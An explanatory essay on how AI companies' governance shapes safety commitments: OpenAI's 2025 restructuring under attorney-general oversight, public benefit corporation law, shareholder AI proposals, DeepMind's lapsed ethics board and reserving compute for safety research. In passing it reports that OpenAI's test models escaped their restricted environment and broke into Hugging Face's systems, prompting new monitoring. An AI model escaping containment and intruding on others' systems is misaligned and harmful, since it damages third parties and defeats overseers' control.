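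The staff may have had motives besides money. The dismissal surprised them, and many may have trusted Altman more than the directors. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter describes its account as partly speculative.

### How the attorneys general got a say

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan for a new public benefit corporation to run the business, while the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have kept some shares but lost control of the business. OpenAI argued that donations and investments with capped returns could not cover the cost of building advanced AI.

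Investors were also pressing for the nonprofit to give up control. *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* describes reports that investors in the two latest funding rounds could reclaim their money if this did not happen by certain deadlines. They may have been able to reclaim as much as $26.6 billion plus interest.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review in October 2024, when news of the plan first emerged. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), her legal basis was that the attorney general represents the people a Delaware nonprofit is supposed to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charities that do business or hold assets in his state, even if they are incorporated elsewhere.

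A charity controlled OpenAI, so its directors could not simply give that control away or sell it for less than it was worth. As the company grew, the control that the attorneys general had to protect became more valuable. They have no comparable power over Anthropic, which has never been a charity. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to make such a company follow its stated purpose.

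In May 2025, after talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI said that the nonprofit would stay in control. Jennings then spent months reviewing the revised plan, with help from outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis. On 28 October she announced that she would not object, and OpenAI completed the restructuring the same day.

### What survived and what went

The table draws mainly on the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) from Not For Private Gain, a campaign by lawyers and advocacy groups that opposed the restructuring.

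| | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Full control of the business | Only the votes of a minority shareholder | Appoints all the company's directors and can remove them |
| Mission comes before profit | In all decisions | In none | In safety and security decisions |
| Investors' returns | Capped | Uncapped | Uncapped |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26%, then worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares |
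| Very advanced AI | Reserved for the nonprofit to govern | Not reserved | Not reserved |

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, gets its power over directors from a special class of stock called Class N. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) says the foundation keeps control as long as it holds this stock, and leaves any decision to give it up to the foundation's board. The company also needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission or sell itself. Because the Class N stock already exists, OpenAI should not need an exception from a stock exchange to keep it after listing.

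The company's other shareholders also have some power over the directors. Shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. The other shareholders cannot choose the replacements. If each share has one vote and the foundation uses its 26% to oppose a removal, about nine in ten of the remaining votes would have to favour it. If the foundation's stake shrank to 20%, five in six would be enough.

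The memorandum requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security issues. This is stricter than the usual rule for public benefit corporations but narrower than OpenAI's previous rule, because directors can now weigh profit against the mission in other decisions, such as those about lobbying.

The Safety and Security Committee remains part of the foundation's board. It can order the company to reduce a risk or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can attend the company's board meetings but can't be one of its directors.

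Bonta and Jennings also obtained duties that had not applied before:

- The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.
- Its senior staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter.
- The foundation must give him 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a new mission for the company or a reduction in its own power over directors.
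- He can hire experts to examine such a proposal and charge the foundation for reasonable costs.

The notice gives Bonta time to go to court, but not a veto. OpenAI can't end the agreement without his written consent.

Some of the terms are hard for outsiders to assess because OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the safety committee its approval rights, or said which decisions count as "safety and security". The memorandum reserves no computing power for safety work, although OpenAI had pledged a fifth of what it had secured by 2023.

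### What the nonprofit got for the caps

Without the full terms of the old caps, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the nonprofit got a fair price for giving them up. A simplified example, which ignores the nonprofit's earlier 2% stake, shows what the answer depends on. Suppose investors and staff could have received a total of $1 trillion before reaching their caps.

If OpenAI eventually paid out $500 billion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the caps, but would get $130 billion from a 26% stake. If OpenAI paid out $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $4 trillion under the caps, but would get only $1.3 trillion from its stake. The two arrangements are worth the same if OpenAI pays out about $1.35 trillion, so the nonprofit does better under the new terms unless AI transforms the economy and OpenAI captures much of the gain.

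The right to more shares would narrow the gap in the second case. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation will receive "significant additional equity" if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. The 26% stake implies a valuation of $500 billion, so the company would have to be worth over $5 trillion, if the number of shares stayed the same. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this gives the foundation a reason to favour speed, when its safety committee is supposed to be the body that can slow the company down.

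OpenAI no longer caps investors' returns. Investors and the foundation now hold the same type of stock, which OpenAI presents as an advantage because the foundation has more to give to charity when the business makes more money. But the people who can halt a release therefore belong to an organisation that could lose billions of dollars by doing so.

### Has the foundation used its power?

Robert Weissman, of the advocacy group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. His concern is easier to understand given that every foundation director except Kolter also joined the company's board, so they have to supervise decisions they helped to make.

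Kolter's testimony in May 2026 partly answers Weissman. He said that the safety committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that it had caused other delays by requesting more information, and that nobody had resisted. The public does not know which models were delayed or for how long, so the delays may have been routine.

A more serious test came that July, when OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their restricted environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public evidence that the committee had known of the earlier warning signs, or that it had any dedicated staff. The models had not been released, so the committee's power to halt a release could not have prevented the break-in. The committee would have needed to know how OpenAI was testing the models, but its members are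 all part-time directors.

The OpenAI Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, to its board and to the safety committee. He observes the company's board but has no seat on it, so the foundation now has two directors without a seat there, as the agreements require. The committee also gains another member who can judge technical evidence for himself.

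### Does equity pull AI companies towards profit?

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales (2017) used the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of listed companies to abandon social commitments. Suppose a company's shares trade at $10, and a bidder who plans to scrap its safety tests offers $11. A shareholder with 100 shares makes an extra $100 by selling and has almost no effect on whether the bid succeeds, so even one who values the tests may sell. A board that expects this may scrap the tests itself to raise the share price and deter the bidder.

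The *Harvard Law Review* chapter argues that private AI companies drift for a different reason. OpenAI and Anthropic limited the power of ordinary shareholders but gave equity to employees and technology suppliers, whom the companies can't easily replace. These "superstakeholders", as the chapter calls them, want higher profits, as shareholders do, and can also stop the company from working. At the trial in 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said his stake was worth about $30 billion.

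One proposal in the chapter is to pay staff more if the company meets safety goals. But such awards typically pay out after about three years, while some harms from today's research might take decades to appear. Another proposal is to raise money through bonds that become more expensive for the company if it abandons its mission, and use that money to pay staff and suppliers in cash. But few investors want to buy such bonds, and an AI company needs a lot of money.

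The 2025 outcome supports part of the argument, since investors and staff got uncapped returns and the nonprofit lost its special authority over very advanced AI. But the chapter dismissed traditional shareholders as a "virtually nonexistent threat", which looks mistaken if investors really could reclaim billions of dollars unless the nonprofit gave up control. OpenAI wanted their money, which gave them leverage without having to threaten to resign or switch off a server.

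The argument is less accurate about control. If employees, suppliers and investors had been the only ones with influence, OpenAI would probably have carried out the December 2024 plan. The attorneys general had no equity and supplied nothing OpenAI needed to run its models, but they could sue it. The chapter mentions this right but leaves it out of its prediction. It also concludes that people who think AI is dangerous should not leave the problem to companies' private arrangements, and the attorneys general's intervention supports that conclusion.

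A strong legal position would not necessarily have helped the board in 2023. An attorney general can stop a charity from giving up its power over a company, but can't stop the company's staff from quitting. If the safety committee blocked a very valuable model today, employees could threaten to leave again, and nothing in the memorandum would prevent that.

### What the Musk verdict decided

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years, sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of betraying its charitable purpose and enriching themselves. He wanted Altman off the board and damages paid to OpenAI's charitable arm. OpenAI replied that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever, and that Musk sued because he had failed to get control of it.

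On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, a nine-member jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The time limit was three years, according to Fortune (2026). The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims. Michigan Public (2026) reports that she said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding.

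The verdict did not settle whether Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust, or whether OpenAI's move towards profit was lawful. The jury also did not reach the question of whether Microsoft had helped with any breach (Law360, *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*). Musk said he would appeal (The Decoder, 2026).

The time limit makes a founding promise especially hard to enforce, because a company can move away from it gradually. OpenAI added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, took billions of dollars from Microsoft over the following years and removed the caps in 2025. A donor who sues after the first step may be unable to show much harm, but waiting for clearer evidence risks missing the deadline. Jennings and Bonta did not have to prove that anyone had broken a promise, and they reviewed the new structure before it took effect, when OpenAI still had a reason to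 accept their conditions.

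## Can a large, listed or acquired company still take on new safety duties?

OpenAI accepted new duties in its tenth year because two state officials could hold up a restructuring it wanted. Few large companies face officials with that power, so new duties usually have to come from a company's own directors and shareholders, or from a bargain with the seller of a business it is buying.

### Becoming a public benefit corporation late

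When Delaware created the PBC in 2013, it made the status very hard to adopt after founding. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code* set no special vote for a company that had not yet received payment for its shares. Once it had been paid, a company needed approval from 90% of the outstanding shares of every class, including classes that normally had no vote. A fund with just over a tenth of the preferred stock could block the change. If investors held 80% of the company as preferred stock, that stake would be only about 8% of the company.

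Shareholders who had not voted for the change also got appraisal rights, which let them cash out their shares at a fair value set by a court. Delaware lowered both barriers in 2015 and removed them in 2020.

| From | Vote to become a PBC | Vote to stop being one | Appraisal rights on becoming a PBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 90% of every class | Two-thirds of every class | Yes |
| 2015 | Two-thirds of the voting stock | Two-thirds | Not at listed companies |
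| 2020 | Usually a majority of the voting stock | Usually a majority | No |

In 2020, Delaware legislators removed the requirement for a two-thirds shareholder vote to become a public benefit corporation, or PBC (WSGR; Delaware General Assembly, *Chapter 256*). They lowered the threshold to a majority, both for becoming a PBC and for ceasing to be one (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2020).

Appraisal rights were a serious obstacle for private companies between 2015 and 2020. A company worth $10 billion could win its vote with two-thirds of the shares in favour and still owe the other shareholders up to $3.3 billion in cash. Today a private company needs only the vote ordinarily required to change its charter, plus the consent of any investors with a contractual veto.

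### The first listed company to convert

As of July 2020, WSGR knew of no listed Delaware company that had become a public benefit corporation. Veeva Systems, which sells cloud software to drug companies, was the first. Veeva (2021) announced that 99% of voting shareholders had supported the change, which took effect on 1 February 2021.

Cooley PubCo (2021), a blog on corporate law, reports that Veeva had about 136 million shares with one vote each and 15 million with ten. The ten-vote shares therefore carried about 52% of the votes and could have passed the proposal alone if all their holders agreed. But the 99% result also required broad support from holders of one-vote shares. Even if every opposing vote came from one-vote shares, about 98% of the votes cast with those shares were in favour.

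In Cooley PubCo's view, Veeva would have succeeded under the old rules too. That is probably right for the two-thirds rule but less certain for the 90% rule, which counted unvoted shares as votes against. With 99% support among voters, Veeva would have needed the holders of about 91% of its shares to vote.

Investors also had to give up little for the new purpose. Veeva's *Proxy Statement* (2020) defines it as making customers' industries more productive and creating high-quality jobs. The board said it expected no effect on existing financial targets and did not think the new duty would require it to sacrifice long-term shareholder value. Shareholders might have been less willing to support a clause that could delay Veeva's most profitable product.

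On the same ballot, Veeva asked shareholders to end its staggered board, a takeover defence. Ending it required two-thirds of all votes, a higher threshold than changing the company's purpose.

### When the board is opposed

Later in 2021, shareholders at 15 other listed companies voted on proposals to become benefit corporations, and this time every board opposed them. Faegre Drinker's *Shareholder Proposals Requesting Conversion to Public Benefit Corporations* (2021) reports that support was generally between 1% and 3%. It was highest at the review site Yelp, at nearly 12%.

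Twelve of the companies had signed a 2019 Business Roundtable statement, promising to serve customers, workers, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. The investors behind the proposals argued that converting would give this promise legal force. Most boards replied that they already considered these groups, that the new form was untested, or that converting would cost too much.

Google's owner, Alphabet, and Facebook were among the 15. Their proposals would have taken effect only if the founders also gave up enough ten-vote shares for other shares to carry at least 60% of the votes. The founders' votes reduced support at those two companies. But most of the others had no controlling founder, and their shareholders rejected the idea almost as heavily as Veeva's had accepted it.

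### What the status requires

Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* lets directors of these companies decide how to weigh profit against the public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. They meet their duty if they inform themselves, have no conflict of interest and reach a decision that some sensible person could support.

Suppose a new model would earn $1 billion but might help criminals break into computer networks. A PBC's board could release the model or hold it back, and a court would probably accept either decision if the directors had studied the evidence and had no conflict of interest. Owning shares in the company is not by itself a conflict for this purpose. PBC status therefore protects directors who hold the model back from shareholders who want the $1 billion, but it doesn't require directors to hold it back.

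People harmed by the model could not sue under this duty, because directors do not owe it to them. Only shareholders can sue, and they need at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the company is listed, shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. Before its IPO, when Anthropic was valued at $965 billion, a 2% stake was worth about $19 billion, more than any of the seven co-founders held alone. After the IPO, anyone with about 24,000 shares at the $83 offer price could meet the threshold. Listing made it much easier for shareholders to sue over Anthropic's public purpose, although the lenient standard would still make such a case hard to win.

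A PBC must also report to shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years. It has to publish the report only if its charter or bylaws require it.

### How xAI dropped the status

Delaware's reforms made public benefit corporation (PBC) status easier to abandon as well as to adopt. Founders with 35% of the votes could once have blocked a PBC from becoming an ordinary company. Now a simple majority can approve the change, unless the charter sets a higher threshold.

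xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave up a similar status in Nevada. The Decoder reported that xAI had incorporated there as a benefit corporation, promising "a material positive impact on society and the environment". Nevada law required a yearly public report and an outside assessment of whether the company was keeping its promise.

By 9 May 2024, just over a year after it was incorporated, xAI had ended its status as a benefit corporation. Musk was suing OpenAI that spring for abandoning its charitable purpose. xAI did not announce its change of status, which became widely known only when CNBC reported on state records in August 2025.

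xAI announced $6 billion of new investment later in May 2024. The timing suggests that investors may have preferred an ordinary company, but there is no public evidence that they asked for one. The company was still young and private, so the case is also a warning against assuming that a purpose clause is safe because founders adopted it early. OpenAI's nonprofit control lasted longer partly because officials outside the company could defend it. xAI's status had no comparable defender.

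### What shareholders ask of AI companies

Investors who can't change a charter can still put requests to a shareholder vote. These votes are normally advisory, so directors can ignore a proposal even if it wins a majority. Most proposals about AI have been requests for a report.

Shareholder proposals on AI risks have rarely come close to winning. In 2025 Alphabet's shareholders rejected three requests to study the risks of its AI to free speech, public welfare and human rights, according to Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Rejects Studying AI Risk on Human Rights, Free Speech* (2025). One of them, for an independent assessment of how AI-driven advertising affects human rights, won 14.3% of the vote, according to PRI, an investor network. Amazon's shareholders also rejected a proposal that year for stronger board oversight of AI-related human rights risks, according to GeekWire's coverage of the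 meeting.

The number of shareholder proposals about AI at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta reached double digits for the first time in 2026, but their average support fell to 7.6%, from 9.8% in 2025 and 21.4% in 2024. These figures come from *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote. The requests changed from year to year, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that investors became less worried about AI.

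At Alphabet and Meta, the founders' votes hide what other shareholders think. The table removes an estimate of those votes from the 2026 results.

| Company | Request | Support | Estimated support among other shareholders |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Alphabet | Report on oversight of the data used in AI | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Alphabet | Report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Alphabet | Make the audit committee responsible for AI oversight | 3.7% | 11.5% |
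| Meta | Report on oversight of the data used in AI | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Meta | Report on data protection and AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |

The Alphabet estimates come from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), which assumes that every ten-vote share opposed the proposals. The request about AI data received 1.51 billion of the 12.37 billion votes cast. Subtracting the 8.36 billion votes attached to ten-vote shares leaves 4.01 billion, so support among everyone else was at most about 38%. It was lower if some holders of ten-vote shares supported the request or didn't vote.

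For Meta, corpgov, in *Meta AGM Results*, a personal blog, makes the same calculation by removing Mark Zuckerberg's 3.42 billion votes.

Both sets of estimates suggest that the AI proposals would have failed even with one vote per share. The founders' votes did defeat proposals for equal voting rights, which won 31.1% of the vote at Alphabet and 26.5% at Meta, but an estimated 95.9% and 85.2% among other shareholders. Outside investors were much more willing to vote against the board over their own voting power than over AI.

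Amazon has no founder with a majority of the votes, and its shareholders also sided with the board. PRI's *Report on data usage oversight in AI offerings at AMAZON.COM, INC* records 10.8% support for a request like the ones at Alphabet and Meta. The most popular AI proposal at any of the three companies in 2026 was one at Amazon about the effect of data centres on climate targets, which won 18.4% of the vote. A proposal at Amazon for an AI advisory council focused on workers won almost no votes.

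Glass Lewis thinks investors are reluctant to override a board unless someone has identified a clear problem and a sensible solution. That may explain the result for Alphabet's audit committee, which already had a lot of work. None of the requests in the table would have required a company to test a model or hold one back, so they are weak evidence of how investors would vote on such a rule.

Some shareholder proposals never reach a vote. In 2025 Amazon tried to leave 12 off its ballot, but SEC staff agreed in only five cases. Four of the proposals went to shareholders anyway. The SEC then stopped reviewing most such requests. In 2026 Amazon sought to exclude seven proposals, and none reached the ballot.

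Founders' votes can also keep a proposal from getting a second vote. Under SEC rules, a company can generally refuse to put a proposal to shareholders again if it won less than 5% the first time. The audit committee proposal at Alphabet won less than that, although perhaps one in nine votes from shareholders other than the founders supported it.

### What DeepMind got from Google

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI lab, in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. Facebook had also shown interest, so DeepMind's founders could bargain for an ethics board and a ban on military uses of their technology, and Google agreed to both. *The Economist*'s magazine *1843* reported in 2019 that a separate contract would put the ethics board in control of DeepMind's most advanced AI, if the lab ever built it.

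Google never published who sat on the board, and journalists have described only one meeting, in 2015. DeepMind's founders spent several years seeking more independence, including a legal structure like a nonprofit's. They reportedly argued that a single company should not control such powerful technology. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks.

By then the founders had much less bargaining power. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and Google wrote off £1.1 billion of the lab's debt. Google was also the only shareholder, so it could replace DeepMind's directors. A buyer that has paid for a lab and covered its losses has an understandable reason to refuse to give it up.

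The promise about military use did not last either. In 2018 Google published company-wide principles that ruled out building AI for weapons, but it removed that pledge in February 2025. DeepMind's founders had wanted a similar restriction as a condition of the sale, but no outside body is known to have had the right to enforce it.

The founders kept some influence. In 2023, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research team and put one of the founders, Demis Hassabis, in charge of the combined lab. He may now have more say over how Google develops AI than an ethics board would have had, but he has it as a Google executive, so Google can take it away.

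### What a seller can secure

Sellers have the most bargaining power just before they sign, and lose most of it once the buyer has paid. Any commitment they want to last therefore needs someone to enforce it who has legal rights and some independence from the buyer. The directors of Ben & Jerry's had both, and Fried and Reiter count three legal proceedings between the directors and Unilever. DeepMind's ethics board had no known way to sue Google.

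Suppose the founders of an AI lab are selling it and want the buyer to keep a clause that requires outside testing. If the clause is only in the lab's charter, the buyer can remove it after the sale because it will own all the shares. A contract between the buyer and the founders is better, but the founders will probably work for the buyer and may hold its stock, so they would have good reasons not to sue if it broke the contract.

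The sale contract could instead make the outside tester a party and require the buyer to pay several years of fees into a separate account. The tester would then have the right and the money to go to court. A stronger arrangement would leave the models with a trust, which would license them to the buyer only while testing continued. Either arrangement would probably lower the sale price, and the licence could lower it a great deal because the buyer would not own the models.

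Even in a well-written contract, it is hard to cover work that doesn't exist yet. The buyer could move the lab's researchers to another division and build the next model there. The founders could try to extend the clause to every model the buyer makes, but a company the size of Google is unlikely to accept rules for its whole business as a condition of a $500 million purchase.

### Size or control?

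Google could have created a working ethics board despite its size. The cost would have been trivial, and Google's two founders held most of the votes when it bought DeepMind. Alphabet can also add oversight when its directors want to, as they did in October 2025 by creating a Risk and Compliance Committee. The company then cited that committee when it opposed the proposal about the audit committee. The new committee met only once that year, so its value is still unclear.

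The votes on benefit status also suggest that the board's support matters more than the company's size. In the same year, 99% of voters backed the change at Veeva, while at most of the other 15 companies hardly any did. The comparison is imperfect, because boards tend to propose what they expect to win and Veeva's new purpose cost its investors little. But Veeva made the change despite having many shareholders.

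Size is more of an obstacle when a commitment is expensive and nobody controls a majority of the votes. The board then has to persuade the holders of a majority of all the shares to accept a loss, even though many shareholders won't vote. Founders who control most of the votes don't need to persuade other shareholders, so at companies like Alphabet and Meta a new safety duty depends mainly on whether the founders want it.

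## Does it get harder to reserve computing power for safety work?

A company of any size can reserve computing power for safety work, or withdraw the reservation, because neither requires a shareholder vote. OpenAI made the best-known reservation in July 2023, but people familiar with the team it was meant for say the team never got what OpenAI had promised.

### The fifth that OpenAI promised

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team, Superalignment, which had four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It also promised computing power for this work, but worded the promise in two ways. In the first version, OpenAI was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". The second version spread the same 20% "over the next four years" and dedicated it to the problem as a whole. OpenAI expected many of its teams to contribute,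 so under the second version it could have counted their work too.

Neither version covered computing power that OpenAI obtained after July 2023. Readers could easily miss this limit, and a South China Morning Post headline described the project as using a fifth of OpenAI's computing power.

Less than a year later, Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited six people who knew the team's work, all of whom said the team had never received anything close to 20%. Its computing power came from OpenAI's ordinary computing budget, which the company reassessed every quarter, and executives routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between reviews. One of the six said nobody had defined how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, or 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the rest in the fourth.

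Five of the people said the shortage got worse after OpenAI's board dismissed and reinstated Sam Altman in November 2023. Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with Jan Leike, had voted for the dismissal and stopped helping to run the team afterwards. He had been the leader with the most influence over budgets. Another source said the team had been short of computing power from the beginning. These accounts are anonymous, but Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its remaining 25 or so members to other work.

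OpenAI's four-year promise runs until July 2027, so the company could in theory still deliver most of the 20% in the final year. That would be much easier now, since 20% of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023 is presumably a small part of what it has today.

### How much is a fifth?

Suppose an AI company has 100,000 chips, triples that number each year, and promises a fifth of its chips to safety work for four years. The table compares two readings of the promise, a fifth of the chips the company has when it makes the promise and a fifth of the chips it has each year. The first reading follows OpenAI's phrase "secured to date" and assumes that safety researchers keep the same number of chips throughout.

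| Year | Company's chips | A fifth of the first year's chips | Share of that year's fleet | A fifth of each year's chips |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 100,000 | 20,000 | 20% | 20,000 |
| 2 | 300,000 | 20,000 | 6.7% | 60,000 |
| 3 | 900,000 | 20,000 | 2.2% | 180,000 |
| 4 | 2,700,000 | 20,000 | 0.7% | 540,000 |

Over the four years, the second promise gives safety researchers ten times as much computing power as the first. If the company instead spread the original fifth over the period, at 5% a year, researchers would have 5,000 chips at a time, a quarter of the first promise and a fortieth of the second. The word "secured" is also ambiguous, because it could include chips the company has ordered but not yet received.

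The two promises in the table require the same number of chips in the first year, so the stronger one is easiest to choose then. A company that waits until the fourth year to switch has to free up another 520,000 chips that other teams and customers are already using.

A company could also agree early to a share that rises later. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a forum post, proposes that companies give safety work a quarter of their computing power once AI scores 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The post lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 169. Such a commitment would work like the springing right that gave Anthropic's trust its seats, except that the company would have to turn chips over to safety work just when they had become most valuable. Someone outside the company would need to enforce it.

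### Who else wants the chips?

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing power and took in $11.6 billion of revenue, or about two dollars of revenue for each dollar of computing power. These figures, from its 2026 prospectus and reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), give an idea of what a large company would give up by reserving computing power for safety work.

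The average combines very different uses of computing power. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that in the first half of the year Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing for research and development. With revenue of $16.3 billion, it took in nearly seven dollars for each dollar it spent on serving customers. An additional chip might earn much less than the average one. Still, taking chips from customers would probably reduce revenue immediately, while taking them from research would mainly make Anthropic less competitive later.

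Anthropic also has to order computing power years before it knows who will use it. By November 2026 it had $900.9 billion of purchase and lease commitments, most of them for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*. Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026, and a total of $451.6 billion is due by the end of 2030. Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion of the commitments even if it leaves the capacity idle, as Sean (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. To cover these bills, Anthropic needs to use most of its chips for work that earns money.

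Lenders have the same interest. Forlini lists potential financing of $42 billion from the chip company Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. A lender that relies on revenue from an AI company's chips for repayment could ask the company to limit how many it uses for work that earns no revenue.

Customer demand can also make it harder to reserve computing power for safety work. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use. Many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice, and may well do so if Anthropic runs short of capacity. Dario Amodei said in December 2025 that the company plans its purchases around a low demand forecast, near the 10th percentile, so that it can still pay its bills if demand disappoints. If the forecast is sound, demand will exceed the plan about nine times in ten, and safety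 researchers will then compete with paying customers for chips.

Anthropic seems to have run short of computing power in the third quarter of 2026. It spent $5.0 billion on short-term capacity, which it said cost significantly more than capacity under its long contracts, and this spending was one of the main reasons for its $567 million operating loss (Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Guaranteeing a safety team a fifth of the chips would have made the shortage worse or forced the company to rent even more at the higher price.

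### What a rich company can spare

Anthropic also has far more money than it had as a startup. On top of the $131 billion Mowshowitz counted, the IPO raised $91.6 billion and a private sale of shares another $26.0 billion, according to overfeed.news' *Anthropic announces closing of initial public offering* (2026). Ignoring anything it has spent since, the total is about $249 billion, which is three and a half times what Anthropic owes on its commitments in the first twelve months but not enough to cover them to the end of 2030.

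Anthropic already gives safety work more computing power than a young company could. In September 2026, it began publishing how it divides its computing power, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* that safety work used about 6% of the computing power for AI research and development in one week of that month. If the share was the same throughout the first half of the year, safety work used about $580 million worth of computing power in that period. A startup with a $10 million computing bill would provide less than 2% of that amount even if it gave all its computing power to safety work.

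The 6% estimate covers a single week and excludes the computing power that serves customers, and Anthropic has not promised to maintain that share. Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a leading model, so the percentage doesn't measure the company's whole safety effort, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). A shortage of skilled people may limit a team that studies how a model reaches its answers long before a shortage of chips does.

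In August 2026, after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI introduced new monitoring for its riskiest work, which adds about 20% to the computing power that work requires (Constantin (2026), *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). OpenAI said it would not bill customers for this. The 20% is unrelated to the 2023 figure, since OpenAI has not set aside a fifth of its computing power. But this kind of rule grows with the company automatically, without any argument over what "secured to date" means. If OpenAI does three times as much risky work, it has to do three times as much monitoring.

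Long purchase contracts can help safety researchers too. If demand falls, Anthropic will still have to pay for capacity that its customers don't want, and letting researchers use it will cost almost nothing extra. A company could therefore promise safety researchers first claim on spare chips. But they would get the least computing power when the business was growing fastest, which may be when they need it most.

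*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to compare two sources of computing power for safety research. In the model, a company divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research that makes AI more capable. Taking computing power from customers does not change when new capabilities arrive. Taking it from capability research delays them, which gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait longer for better models. Which choice sacrifices less depends on how much customers would gain from the finished technology.

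Gan also tests setting a constant share for safety before anyone knows how well safety research will work. In the cases he tried, this did almost as well as waiting to find out, unless the safety work also made AI more capable. The result depends on the model's assumptions, but it weakens the argument that a company must know exactly how useful safety research will be before it settles on a share.

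Growth therefore makes reserving computing power for safety work easier to pay for when chips are plentiful and harder when they are scarce. OpenAI's promise to do this ran into trouble when the company was a fraction of its present size, because executives could refuse the safety team's requests and nobody outside the company could overrule them.

### Who could enforce a reservation?

Enforcing a commitment to reserve computing power for safety requires measuring how companies use it. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log the chip-hours and type of work for every computing job, then publish the totals and let auditors check them. They think strong auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. That error would not hide the change in their example, where capability research falls from 66% of a company's computing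 power to 20%, but it could be as large as the entire safety share at a company like Anthropic.

Auditors would also have to agree on what counts as safety work. A project that teaches a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company could meet a 20% target by relabelling work it was already doing. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather have a definition that counts some harmless work as capability research than one that lets capability research pass as something else.

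Once a company has a definition, it can write the reservation down in several places.

| Form | Who can enforce it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Board policy | The board | The board |
| Charter clause | Shareholders, in court | The board and shareholders |
| Contract with an outside body | The outside body, in court | The company and the outside body together |
| Shares given to a separate charity | The charity's directors and the state attorney general | The charity's directors, within its purpose |
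| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Anthropic's board for now, and later the fund's managers | Anthropic's board for now |

A board can dismiss a chief executive who ignores its policy on reserving computing power for safety work, though it can also drop the policy at any meeting. Researchers who don't get the chips reserved for them can only complain or resign, as Leike did.

A charter clause reserving chips for safety work would last longer, because removing it takes a charter amendment. Shareholders could sue a board that ignored it, though many of them might prefer the revenue those chips could earn. The clause could also set the wrong share. If safety researchers could make good use of only 8% of the chips, a 20% rule would leave 12% idle or encourage the company to relabel other work as safety research.

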